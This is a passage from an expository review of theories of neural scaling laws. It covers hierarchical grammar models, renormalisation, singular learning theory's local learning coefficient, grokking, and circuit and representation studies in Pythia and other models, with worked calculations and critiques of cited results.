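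Symbols farther apart in the tree have weaker correlations, so each step needs m² times as much data as the one before. Each step also multiplies the excess loss by m/v^(s−1), which is less than 1. The excess loss therefore falls as a power of D with exponent

log(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 log m)

The fraction inside the logarithm is upside down in the paper, which would make the loss rise with more data. For v = 16, m = 8 and s = 2, each step halves the excess loss and needs 64 times as much data as the one before, so the exponent is 1/6.

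Each level removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, whereas the steps in the quantization model shrink relative to it. On logarithmic axes, the curve is therefore a staircase that follows a straight line. The loss may change abruptly at each level, but it follows a power law over many levels.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart also made some rules more common than others and found that the effect depended on the task. They gave the rules at one level the frequencies p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)) and left the other levels uniform.

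For naming the class, the single S-shaped drop turned into a power law. A group that uses the k-th most common rule now needs

D_k = v m^(h−1) / p_k

examples, and the test error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Both formulas have the same form as in the quantization model, with v m^(h−1) in place of τ, the number of examples needed to learn a quantum. The hierarchy thus supplies a value for a constant that the quantization model leaves open. For v = m = 10 and h = 3, τ is 1,000. Experiments with convolutional networks confirmed the exponent and showed that the power law begins only when D is well above v m^(h−1).

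When networks predicted the next symbol, unequal frequencies changed the local shape of the curve but not its overall exponent, which still depended only on the hierarchy. Networks can learn common rules from less data than rare ones, so unequal frequencies probably spread out each step and make the staircase smoother. If real text behaved this way, skill frequencies would not determine a language model's scaling exponent, contrary to the quantization model. But real grammars are ambiguous, and their rules don't all produce groups of the same size. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold when frequencies are unequal at every level, but they tested unequal frequencies at only one level at a time.

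### Exponents from the statistics of text

The theory that predicts a data exponent from text statistics, which Liu and Gore dispute for long training, applies the same idea to real language. In place of levels in a known tree, Cagnetta and colleagues use the distance between tokens. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β), and the sampling noise from D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). A network can detect the correlation only while it exceeds the noise, so it can use context up to a distance of about

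n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the unpredictability of the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of tokens of context, the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by language models) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

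For the stories, ten times as much text extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the excess loss to about 65% of its previous value. Each distance has its own threshold, and the distances increase one token at a time, which would explain how a smooth curve can come from many thresholds. But in the grammar, the context grows by a factor of s at each level.

Besides the slope, the theory predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will coincide after D is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did in GPT-2-style models for both texts. For a LLaMA-style model trained on the stories, the curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, clearly below the measured value, and the researchers can't explain this.

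β comes from counting pairs of tokens in the text. There are too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Models of other types gave similar curves, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but its estimate still depends on the loss, which the theory is supposed to explain.

They also fitted γ to the loss itself, without subtracting the unpredictability that would remain with unlimited context. This gives a smaller exponent than fitting the excess loss would, which might explain part of the gap between these values and the one third that Liu and Gore find. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models can process more than 100,000. On WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so a larger experiment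 might find a different exponent.

Other work questions whether power-law scaling requires power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained models on artificial data such as random walks on graphs and, according to Cagnetta and colleagues, found power-law scaling even where the data contained no explicit power law. The random hierarchy model with equally common rules also produces power-law scaling for next-symbol prediction.

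### Renormalisation

Physicists used renormalisation to explain universality classes. The method describes one system at successively larger scales. Each round starts with coarse-graining, which replaces groups of small parts with single larger ones. Rescaling then adjusts the description so that it can be compared with the original.

Percolation provides a simple example. Take a triangular grid in which each site is occupied with probability p, and divide the sites into groups of three. Replace each group with a single site, occupied if at least two of the three were, and shrink the grid so that the new sites are as close together as the old ones. The new probability is

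p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is exactly ½, p′ is also ½, and the grid looks the same at every scale. This is the percolation threshold. If p starts at 0.45, further rounds give 0.43, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.26, and the grid gradually empties. If it starts at 0.55, the grid fills up.

Near ½, the same formula multiplies the distance from the threshold by 1.5 in each round, while all lengths shrink by a factor of √3. The typical width of a cluster must therefore grow as |p − ½|^(−ν), with ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.35, close to the exact value of 4/3.

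Quantities that grow from round to round, like the distance from the threshold, are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. Many details of how the grid is built are irrelevant. They can move the threshold but don't change the exponents, so different systems can belong to one universality class. A similar calculation for neural networks could in principle link individual features to scaling exponents and show which internal details a theory can ignore.

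### Scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Brill, proposed building interpretability tools on this model (*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*). They argue that networks organise information at many scales, from grammar to the topic of a whole text, and that researchers should track how small features combine into larger ones. They also want to bound how much the details a tool discards can affect the network's behaviour.

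They distinguish the coarse-graining that a network does from the kind a researcher imposes. Their clearest example of the first is an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. At high noise only the overall composition remains, and finer detail appears as the noise decreases. Sparse autoencoders are an example of the second, since with a larger dictionary, one feature for "scientist" may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If a network has its own natural resolution, this splitting might not be a defect of the method, and researchers could choose the dictionary size to match that resolution.

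The proposal borrows several ideas from physics, including a cutoff (the finest detail that a description includes), locality (the principle that parts interact mainly with their neighbours), and the division of quantities into relevant and irrelevant. In a magnet, distance determines both the scale and which parts are neighbours. Nobody knows what should take the place of distance in a language model. Greenspan and colleagues mention context length, network layers and patterns of correlation among activations as candidates, and expect that a single natural scale, if there is one, would combine several of them.

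The proposal is a research agenda, not a claim that neural networks can be renormalised in the strict sense. It does not yet derive a scaling exponent, predict when an ability will appear or provide the guarantees in its title. A modest first test would be to calculate how much a small language model's predictions could change if all features finer than some cutoff were removed, then remove them and measure the actual change. If the change stayed within the calculated limit on new text, including text chosen to exceed it, the comparison with physics would have produced a tested limit on the error from ignoring fine features, which current interpretability tools lack.

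## Can the geometry of the loss surface connect all three?

Renormalisation is meant to show which internal details a theory can ignore. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from changes to the weights that can be ignored because they leave a network's behaviour the same. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a trained solution. Researchers can estimate λ at any checkpoint, for a whole network or a single attention head, and a formula relates it to the loss and the amount of data. λ is therefore a candidate for connecting circuits, abrupt changes and scaling laws.

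### Counting constraints instead of weights

The two-weight network that produces an S-curve multiplies its input by u and then by v. It computes the same function with u = 1 and v = 2 as with u = 4 and v = ½, so its best settings form a curve, uv = s. Statisticians call a model singular if its weights can vary like this without changing the function it computes. The weights of large neural networks can vary in many such ways, so the number of weights overstates how complex a solution is.

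λ measures complexity by volume instead. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume falls roughly as ε^λ. A few small cases show what this counts:

- One weight w with an excess loss of w² has to lie within √ε of zero. The allowed range has width 2√ε, so λ = ½.
- If the excess loss is w⁴, the allowed range is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ = ¼.
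- A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.
- Two weights with an excess loss of (u + v)² have λ = ½ between them, because an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other.

If the data determine all d weights of a network, λ = d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) also describes λ as the number of bits needed to narrow the weights down to settings with half the excess loss, because halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

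### How more data can favour a more complex solution

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability instead of choosing one. After n training examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to e^(−nL(w)) times a prior, where L(w) is the average loss on those examples and the prior expresses how plausible w was before training. This distribution over weights is called the posterior.

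To compare two solutions, add up the posterior probability of all the settings near each. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contributes almost nothing, because its exponential factor is tiny. The settings within 1/n of the minimum fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

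The solution with the lowest F is the most probable. The first term grows faster than the second, so a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any fixed disadvantage in complexity.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 15. With 1,000 examples, F is 579 for the simple solution and 604 for the complex one, which makes the simple one tens of billions of times more probable. With 10,000 examples, F is 5,192 for the simple solution and 5,138 for the complex one, so the complex one is more probable. The two values of F are equal when 0.01n = 5 log n, at n ≈ 4,200.

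This change is abrupt and happens at a predictable number of examples, which is what a joint theory needs. But L and λ alone can't give an exact forecast, because the formula leaves out terms that stay roughly constant as n grows. If those terms differed by 3 between the two solutions, the crossing would move by about 340 examples.

A single crossing is also not a phase transition in the strict sense. In the example, the odds go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one against it over about 520 examples, or 12% of the crossing point. If the gap in λ were 50 instead of 5, the crossing would come near 54,500 examples and the same change in odds would take about 510, only 1% of the crossing point. The switch therefore gets sharper, relative to the crossing point, as the gap in λ grows. Calling it a phase transition requires showing that the gap grows with the size of the system.

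### From polygons to the stages of a language model

The first test, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) by Chen, Lau and co-workers, used a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network squeezes several features into two activations. The features' directions form the corners of a polygon, and different polygons are competing solutions. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues cite this work for the point that competition between solutions can produce a first-order transition in the posterior, a sharp switch at a critical sample size. The 2023 paper's title distinguishes this Bayesian switch from a dynamical one, in which a single network moves from one solution to another during training. The free energy formula predicts only the Bayesian switch, and later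 work mostly concerns the dynamical one.

Nobody can calculate λ for larger networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and co-workers introduced the usual estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It randomly disturbs the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and measures how much the average loss rises. They applied it to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and to image and language models.

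Hoogland and co-workers used λ in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025) to follow a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters through 50,000 training steps. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues list the five stages they found in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025). The network learned which pairs of tokens are common, then learned longer and interrupted sequences, then formed previous-token heads, then induction heads, and finally converged. Changes in λ coincided with changes in ability, so λ picked out the period in which a known circuit formed, even though it is calculated without any information about circuits. But λ doesn't identify the circuit, and the names of the stages came from other tests of what the network could do.

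Wang and colleagues measured λ for individual attention heads by disturbing one head's weights at a time and keeping all other weights fixed. The heads' λ curves were similar at first but later separated, and when an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as induction. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower λ than heads that memorise many common sequences. λ therefore seems to measure roughly how long a description of a head's work would have to be.

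The two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher λ on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters. This is modest evidence, since it rests on examples from one pair of heads, but the ablation supported a prediction already made from λ.

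### Grokking as a move to a simpler solution

In the worked example, more data favours a more complex solution. Grokking should instead favour a simpler one. Memorising the training examples and computing the answer both fit the data almost perfectly, so the loss terms nearly cancel and the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy. If the general solution is simpler, the posterior favours it.

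Cullen and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks trained to add numbers modulo a prime p, with each hidden neuron squaring its input. Across 100 random seeds with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the estimated λ rose to a peak before the network generalised, then declined as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The estimates used only training data, so λ contained information about generalisation that the training loss didn't show. They didn't test whether the peak could forecast when a new run would grok.

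They also derived formulas for λ, but these don't support the explanation as well as the curves do. With K hidden neurons, the formulas give at most pK/2 for memorising and K(3p − 1)/2 for the general solution. For the network in the main experiment, that is at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising, whereas the explanation requires the general solution to have the smaller λ.

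The comparison isn't fair, because the first formula holds the first layer fixed, which leaves out two thirds of the weights. The second assumes that no neurons duplicate one another, and Cullen and colleagues warn that trained networks may have a lower λ than it gives. Still, 81,000 is more than 99% of the highest λ a network with that many weights could have, so it can hardly explain why the general solution is simple. The measured λ also grew in proportion to K, which suggests that wide networks don't just contain a small solution plus spare neurons.

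The data set doesn't grow during grokking, so we can't use the crossing in n to predict when grokking happens. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing with a rule from chemistry, in which the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times scattered widely around a line with a consistent slope. Lakkapragada counts this as support, although the line slopes down and the rule as written, with a positive temperature, would make it slope up. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, even the direction of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he calls the result inconclusive.

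A more basic reason to expect little from this rule is that the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting and final states, not on the energy difference between them. Nobody yet has a good way to measure such a barrier in a neural network, and Lakkapragada lists this as an open problem.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet try to use the theory to control the structure a network develops, an approach they call patterning. If researchers know how each piece of training data affects that structure, they could work backwards and choose data that produces the structure they want.

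They start with a quantity called a susceptibility, which physicists use for the response of a material to an outside field. Here it is the response of some internal measurement to a small change in the data. For an attention head C and a token y in context x, it is

χ = −Cov(excess loss from disturbing C, loss on y − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance over many weight settings near the trained ones. The head and the token are linked if the loss on that token tends to move in a characteristic way when the head is disturbed. Collecting these numbers in a table χ gives

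dμ = χ dh

where dh is a small change in how much each piece of data counts in training and dμ is the resulting change in the internal measurements. To bring about a desired dμ, one solves this equation for the smallest suitable dh.

The first experiment used the 3-million-parameter transformer. One of the main patterns in the table linked repeated text to the induction heads, so the researchers changed how much the tokens in that pattern counted in the training loss. They trained four networks at each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4. At weight 0, induction heads hardly formed. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the prefix matching test. Networks trained normally usually had one induction head, while those at weight 4 often had three.

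The intervention worked, but it is not a demanding test of the theory. The tokens it selects are largely the ones that a copying rule predicts, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. Without the loss on those tokens, the network gets little training signal for copying. A simple program that looks for repeated pairs of tokens might select nearly the same text. Comparing the two selections would show what susceptibilities add.

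The second experiment is more interesting because the right data were less obvious. Small transformers had to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training set left out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could therefore score perfectly on the training set by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which method it learned, because counting misclassifies them.

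Since both methods fit the training data, the theory predicts that the posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that should raise λ for one method more than for the other. They then made more sequences of each kind and trained 100 networks on each data set.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
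|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are almost nested | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

As predicted, all 100 networks learned to count with the almost nested sequences, and more networks learned to check nesting with the almost equal ones. In the second case, though, λ changed in a way Wang and Murfet hadn't intended. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that assumes small changes. In both cases the relative values of λ moved in the direction that fits the outcome. This is the best evidence so far that λ is related to which algorithm a network learns, though the choice was between two known algorithms on an artificial task.

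### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

These experiments used small networks. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether geometry and circuits agree in a real language model. They found a circuit by intervention alone before comparing it with the geometry, which avoids circularly using λ to define the unit it is supposed to explain.

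Ji and colleagues measured all 144 components of Pythia-1B (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers) at all 154 public checkpoints. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets of four types, where each closing bracket has to match the last one left open. The finished model ranked the right closing bracket first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were new opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

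Ji and colleagues used ablations and related tests to assign 26 components to five stages, which encode the token, keep track of the open brackets, read the type needed, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. In the strongest check, they removed the directions that encode the open brackets from the components that write them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

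To measure the geometry, they moved the weights of one component and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. Close to the trained weights, this change grows as the square of the distance, faster in some directions than in others. The Fisher trace is the sum of these growth rates over all directions. They then compared changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the effect of removing the component. After they allowed for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the rank correlation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of components.

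Most of this agreement reflects a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation history with the median history of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the history of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. Still, 82% of components matched their own history better than these substitutes would lead one to expect, so a specific link remained in many cases. But a component's Fisher trace alone is more informative about what is happening to the model in general than about that component.

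The Fisher trace also differs from λ. Suppose the data constrain two directions in each of two components, with steepness 1 in the first and 100 in the second. λ is 1 for both, but the second has 100 times the trace. A component can therefore become much more important while λ stays the same. This seems to have happened in Pythia. A count of steep directions, the measure closest to λ, followed changes in ablation effects fairly well among the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all among the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues conclude that the components in the circuit grew stronger along directions the data already constrained.

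For the same reason, λ can't provide the share of the loss that each unit accounts for, which a theory of loss needs. Another of their measures, how the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly, does much better. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in the ablation effect at 0.97. But turning the output down slightly is a mild form of ablation, so this is close to comparing ablation with itself.

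A component's geometry also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues traced a rise in the component's Fisher trace late in training to changes in earlier layers that altered its input. Its own weights would have lowered the trace. When several components do the same job, studying each one separately misses their joint effect. Removing all eight heads in the first layer did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone, and the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of only 0.03 with this joint effect.

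At the final checkpoint, components with higher estimates of λ generally had larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit for natural text, but the weaker result still matters because a theory of language models has to work on such text.

### What the usual sampler measures

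The standard estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. To see why this works, take a direction in which the excess loss is ½μw². The samples then have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), so the direction adds ½ to λ̂ however steep it is. To produce samples, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics repeats three small moves: a step downhill on the loss, a pull back towards the trained weights and a random kick.

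Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the random kicks overwhelm the other two. With the reference software's standard settings, sampling moved the weights by about three times their typical size. None of the 48 sampling runs ended with the model's predictions approximately unchanged. The estimate of λ was negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions, although λ itself cannot be negative. The downhill steps had in effect trained the model further on the bracket strings, so its loss fell below the starting value.

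The settings they had used to survey all the components had the opposite problem. The full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Uniform guessing would give 10.83, so the sampled network had lost nearly everything it had learned.

A stronger pull doesn't solve this. The pull has to be about 7,000 times the standard strength to keep the samples close enough. At that strength, the downhill steps make almost no difference, and the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss.

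Ji and colleagues therefore drew random changes of a chosen size, kept only those that preserved the predictions, and weighted them by their loss. In this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The estimate then depends only on the steepness μ_i of each direction:

λ̂ = ½ Σ_i tμ_i / (1 + tμ_i)

Here t combines the size of the random changes with how strongly the weighting favours low loss. A direction with tμ = 100 adds 0.495, one with tμ = 1 adds 0.25, and one with tμ = 0.01 adds 0.005. The formula is therefore a soft count of the directions steeper than about 1/t.

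In Pythia, the count grew as t^0.6 between t = 10⁴ and 10⁶, so a hundredfold increase in t raised the estimate about sixteenfold. If the directions fell into two groups, steep and flat, the count would instead level off at λ once t was large enough. Within that range, then, no single number can be called the λ of a component. The estimate depends on a setting that the researcher chooses, as does the number of clusters in the search for quanta.

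The choice of coordinates matters too, although it doesn't affect λ itself. When Ji and colleagues measured changes in absolute units instead of relative to the size of the weights, the correlation with ablation effects rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on artificial brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural ones. The size of the disturbances also changed, so it isn't clear which change raised the correlations.

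Results are similar in cases with a known answer. For a network that multiplies by two matrices of limited rank, Lakkapragada's estimates had the right quadratic shape, with coefficients 13% to 14% too low. For polynomials, where λ should be half the number of coefficients, the estimates were also too low. This is probably because high powers of numbers below one hardly affect the output, so the estimator misses their coefficients. Lakkapragada instead suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

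None of this disproves the results for small transformers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the values of λ but had reason to trust their order. Their groups of heads matched independently known functions, which would be unlikely if the measurement were meaningless. Ji and colleagues found that the wandering sampler followed the formation of one bracket-related variable in Pythia better than any local measure did, with a correlation of 0.46, though not from one checkpoint to the next. The sampler may be measuring something useful about development other than λ.

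The soft count also suggests another explanation for the grokking results. After the networks had generalised, Cullen and colleagues saw the estimated λ fall while the total curvature of the loss rose, and they concluded that curvature alone doesn't capture complexity. But the number of steep directions can fall while the remaining ones get steeper, so ordinary curvature could produce both trends without the more unusual shapes that singular learning theory was built to handle.

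### Training is not sampling from the posterior

The free energy's predictions are all about the posterior, but researchers train networks by gradient descent. The main argument for applying the theory is that training with random batches resembles Langevin dynamics in some conditions. Wang and Murfet call this correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and regard their retraining results as further evidence for it. Cullen and colleagues use λ only to determine which solution is most probable under the posterior, and attribute the timing to training dynamics.

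The parentheses experiment suggests that the correspondence is loose. When two solutions have the same loss, the odds between them are about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of only 2, the odds are a hundred million to one, so training that sampled from the posterior should produce the same algorithm almost every time. Yet on the original data, networks with different seeds and data orders learned different algorithms. Unless the two values of λ are almost equal, the starting point and the path of training must matter a great deal. λ may still make one algorithm more likely, as the retraining suggests.

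### Does λ give the scaling exponents?

A single value of λ gives the wrong exponent. In Watanabe's theory, if a network can represent the true pattern in the data exactly, the excess loss of Bayesian prediction on new examples is about λ/n. The exponent is therefore always 1 and λ only sets the coefficient, whereas both fits to the Chinchilla data gave exponents below 0.4. The formula also describes one fixed network as the data grow without limit, so it has no term for network size.

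No one seems to have published a derivation of a language model's scaling exponents from λ. Cagnetta and colleagues say that no theory before theirs could quantitatively predict the exponents of a modern language model, and neither their theory nor Liu and Gore's uses λ. Even calculating λ is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still derives upper bounds for networks with a single hidden layer, because an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known value.

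The free energy could still fit into a theory of scaling laws if λ grows as a network learns. Take the quantization model, and suppose that learning the k-th most common skill lowers the average loss by Δp_k and raises λ by a fixed amount c. With D training examples, the skill lowers the free energy once

D Δ p_k > c log D

This is the quantization model's threshold, Dp_k = τ, with τ = (c/Δ) log D, and each skill crosses it at its own dataset size D. The excess loss falls as (D/log D)^(−α/(1+α)), which is the quantization model's data exponent with a logarithmic correction. With α = 1, Δ = 1 and c = 5, learning the tenth skill takes about 7,300 examples and learning the hundredth takes about 1.15 million, or 157 times as many. If τ were constant, the hundredth would take 100 times as many.

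In this combination, each circuit contributes to λ, each crossing is an abrupt change, and together they produce the scaling law. But the exponent still comes from α, the frequencies of the skills. The free energy adds only a value for τ, and only if c is known. The parity tasks with known frequencies would be a good place to measure c. Researchers could train networks on one subtask at a time, estimate how much each subtask adds to λ, and use the formula to predict how many examples each skill needs when one network learns them all together. These tasks have separate skills, known frequencies and networks small enough to sample properly, so if the predictions failed there, there would be little reason to expect them to work for language models.

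## Does internal structure change predictably as models grow?

If every new skill adds to λ, a network's internal structure should become more elaborate as its loss falls. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) proposes more broadly that behaviour scales smoothly because the structure inside networks also changes smoothly with scale. The circuits researchers have managed to read would then be the cases where this structure happens to be easy to interpret. Testing this means measuring structure and loss separately while a network trains or grows.

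### Beliefs about a hidden state

Farrugia-Roberts chose a task for which he could calculate the ideal internal representation. A hidden Markov model with three states generates the training sequences. At each step it moves between states at random and emits one of three symbols, A, B or C. The network receives only the symbols. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities, together called a belief, add up to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that follow different sequences form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and co-workers had already found that a linear probe can recover such beliefs from the last layer of a transformer.

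Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai's group did, with new sequences in every batch. He tracked the excess loss and the probe error, the mean squared difference between the ideal belief and the one the probe reads. Both fell steadily, roughly as power laws, and the fractal he reconstructed from the activations became sharper. He doesn't claim exact power laws, because each curve seems to have several stretches with different exponents.

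He then trained one network for 100 million steps. Its probe error improved for about 30 million steps, then rose again and seemed to level off. His explanation is that a finite transformer can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so its activations settle near them instead. Let h(S) be the activations after S steps, h* the values they approach, b the ideal and δ = b − h*. If the squared distance to h* falls as AS^(−e), the squared distance to the ideal is

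|h(S) − b|² = AS^(−e) − 2(h(S) − h*)·δ + |δ|²

Early in training the first term is by far the largest, so the error follows a power law. Late in training only the last term remains, so the error plateaus at |δ|². The error dips if the activations pass close to b on their way to h*. In one dimension, with h* at 0 and b at 1, activations that move through 10, 3, 1, 0.3 and 0 have squared errors of 81, 4, 0, 0.49 and 1.

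Farrugia-Roberts worked this out at about 50 million steps, after the error had changed direction but before the plateau appeared, so predicting the plateau was a modest success. The model did not fit the curve quantitatively when he assumed a constant angle between δ and the remaining distance.

He warns that he found only a correlation between the two errors and can't say whether better representations cause better predictions. Some correlation is also hard to avoid in this task. With his settings, each state emits one symbol with probability 0.77 and each of the other two with probability 0.11, so the best prediction for the probability of A is 0.11 + 0.66q, where q is the belief in the state that mostly emits A. Because the beliefs can be calculated from the best predictions, a network that predicts well must carry nearly the same information just before its output. (The network applies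 a softmax to that information to get its predictions, so a linear probe may not recover it exactly.) A stricter test would use a process in which some states give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in what comes later.

The experiment also varied only the number of training steps. It shows that one representation improves smoothly during training, which is weaker than showing that structure changes predictably with model size.

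### The same algorithm in different heads

The best evidence across model sizes comes from the Pythia family. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion training tokens. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a sentence that had the opposite answer.

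The circuit for the names task works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. The last heads copy the remaining name to the output or lower the probability of the repeated one.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and the heads involved appeared at about the same time. The name-copying heads, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the names task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which Tigges and colleagues tested only for behaviour, learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as support for the quantization model, because all the models were trained on the same text, so each skill came up equally often.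 But the models also shared a batch size, which affects when induction heads form, so the similar timing may partly reflect the shared training setup.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the algorithm persisted. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed about the same. For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of removing the expected heads with the effect of removing every head that could contribute. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. This agrees with Xu's finding that induction persists while its heads change, and is good evidence that a function can be stable across model sizes even if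 the heads that perform it vary.

Circuit size is less reliable. The number of components in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But this correlation is based on about half a dozen models, and larger models usually have more components available. Circuits also grew and shrank during training while the algorithm stayed the same.

Some of this variation may come from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three independent searches for circuits under each of five input conditions. Nearly nine in ten of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three searches. In five models, the core of connections common to all five conditions gave the correct token 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit did. The share of this core's connections that appeared in all three searches fell with model size,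 from 82% in Pythia-70M to 71% in Pythia-160M and 60% in Pythia-410M. A count of connections may therefore rise with model size partly because the search becomes less repeatable.

Results from other model families make a simple size law less likely. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups, and found much more concentrated circuits in Qwen2.5 at similar sizes. In Qwen2.5, the circuits for recalling facts also collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain model size. Venkatesh calls this abrupt change a phase transition, but the evidence comes from one family and does not include a test of whether the change sharpens in larger systems. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports 52% to 82% structural similarity between modular arithmetic circuits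 in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and cautions against calling them universal.

### What a larger dictionary finds

Counting features instead of heads would avoid the problem of changing heads, and sparse autoencoders have their own scaling law. Their loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many directions, falls as a power law as the number of directions in the dictionary grows. This law describes how well an autoencoder fits one trained network, so it doesn't show how the number of features in a network grows with N. It could still help estimate how many features that one network has, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows why that estimate may be wrong.

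If every feature is a single direction, either present or absent, the quantization model's argument also applies to autoencoders. When feature frequencies follow p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), an autoencoder with K directions learns the K most common features, and its loss above the minimum falls as K^(−α).

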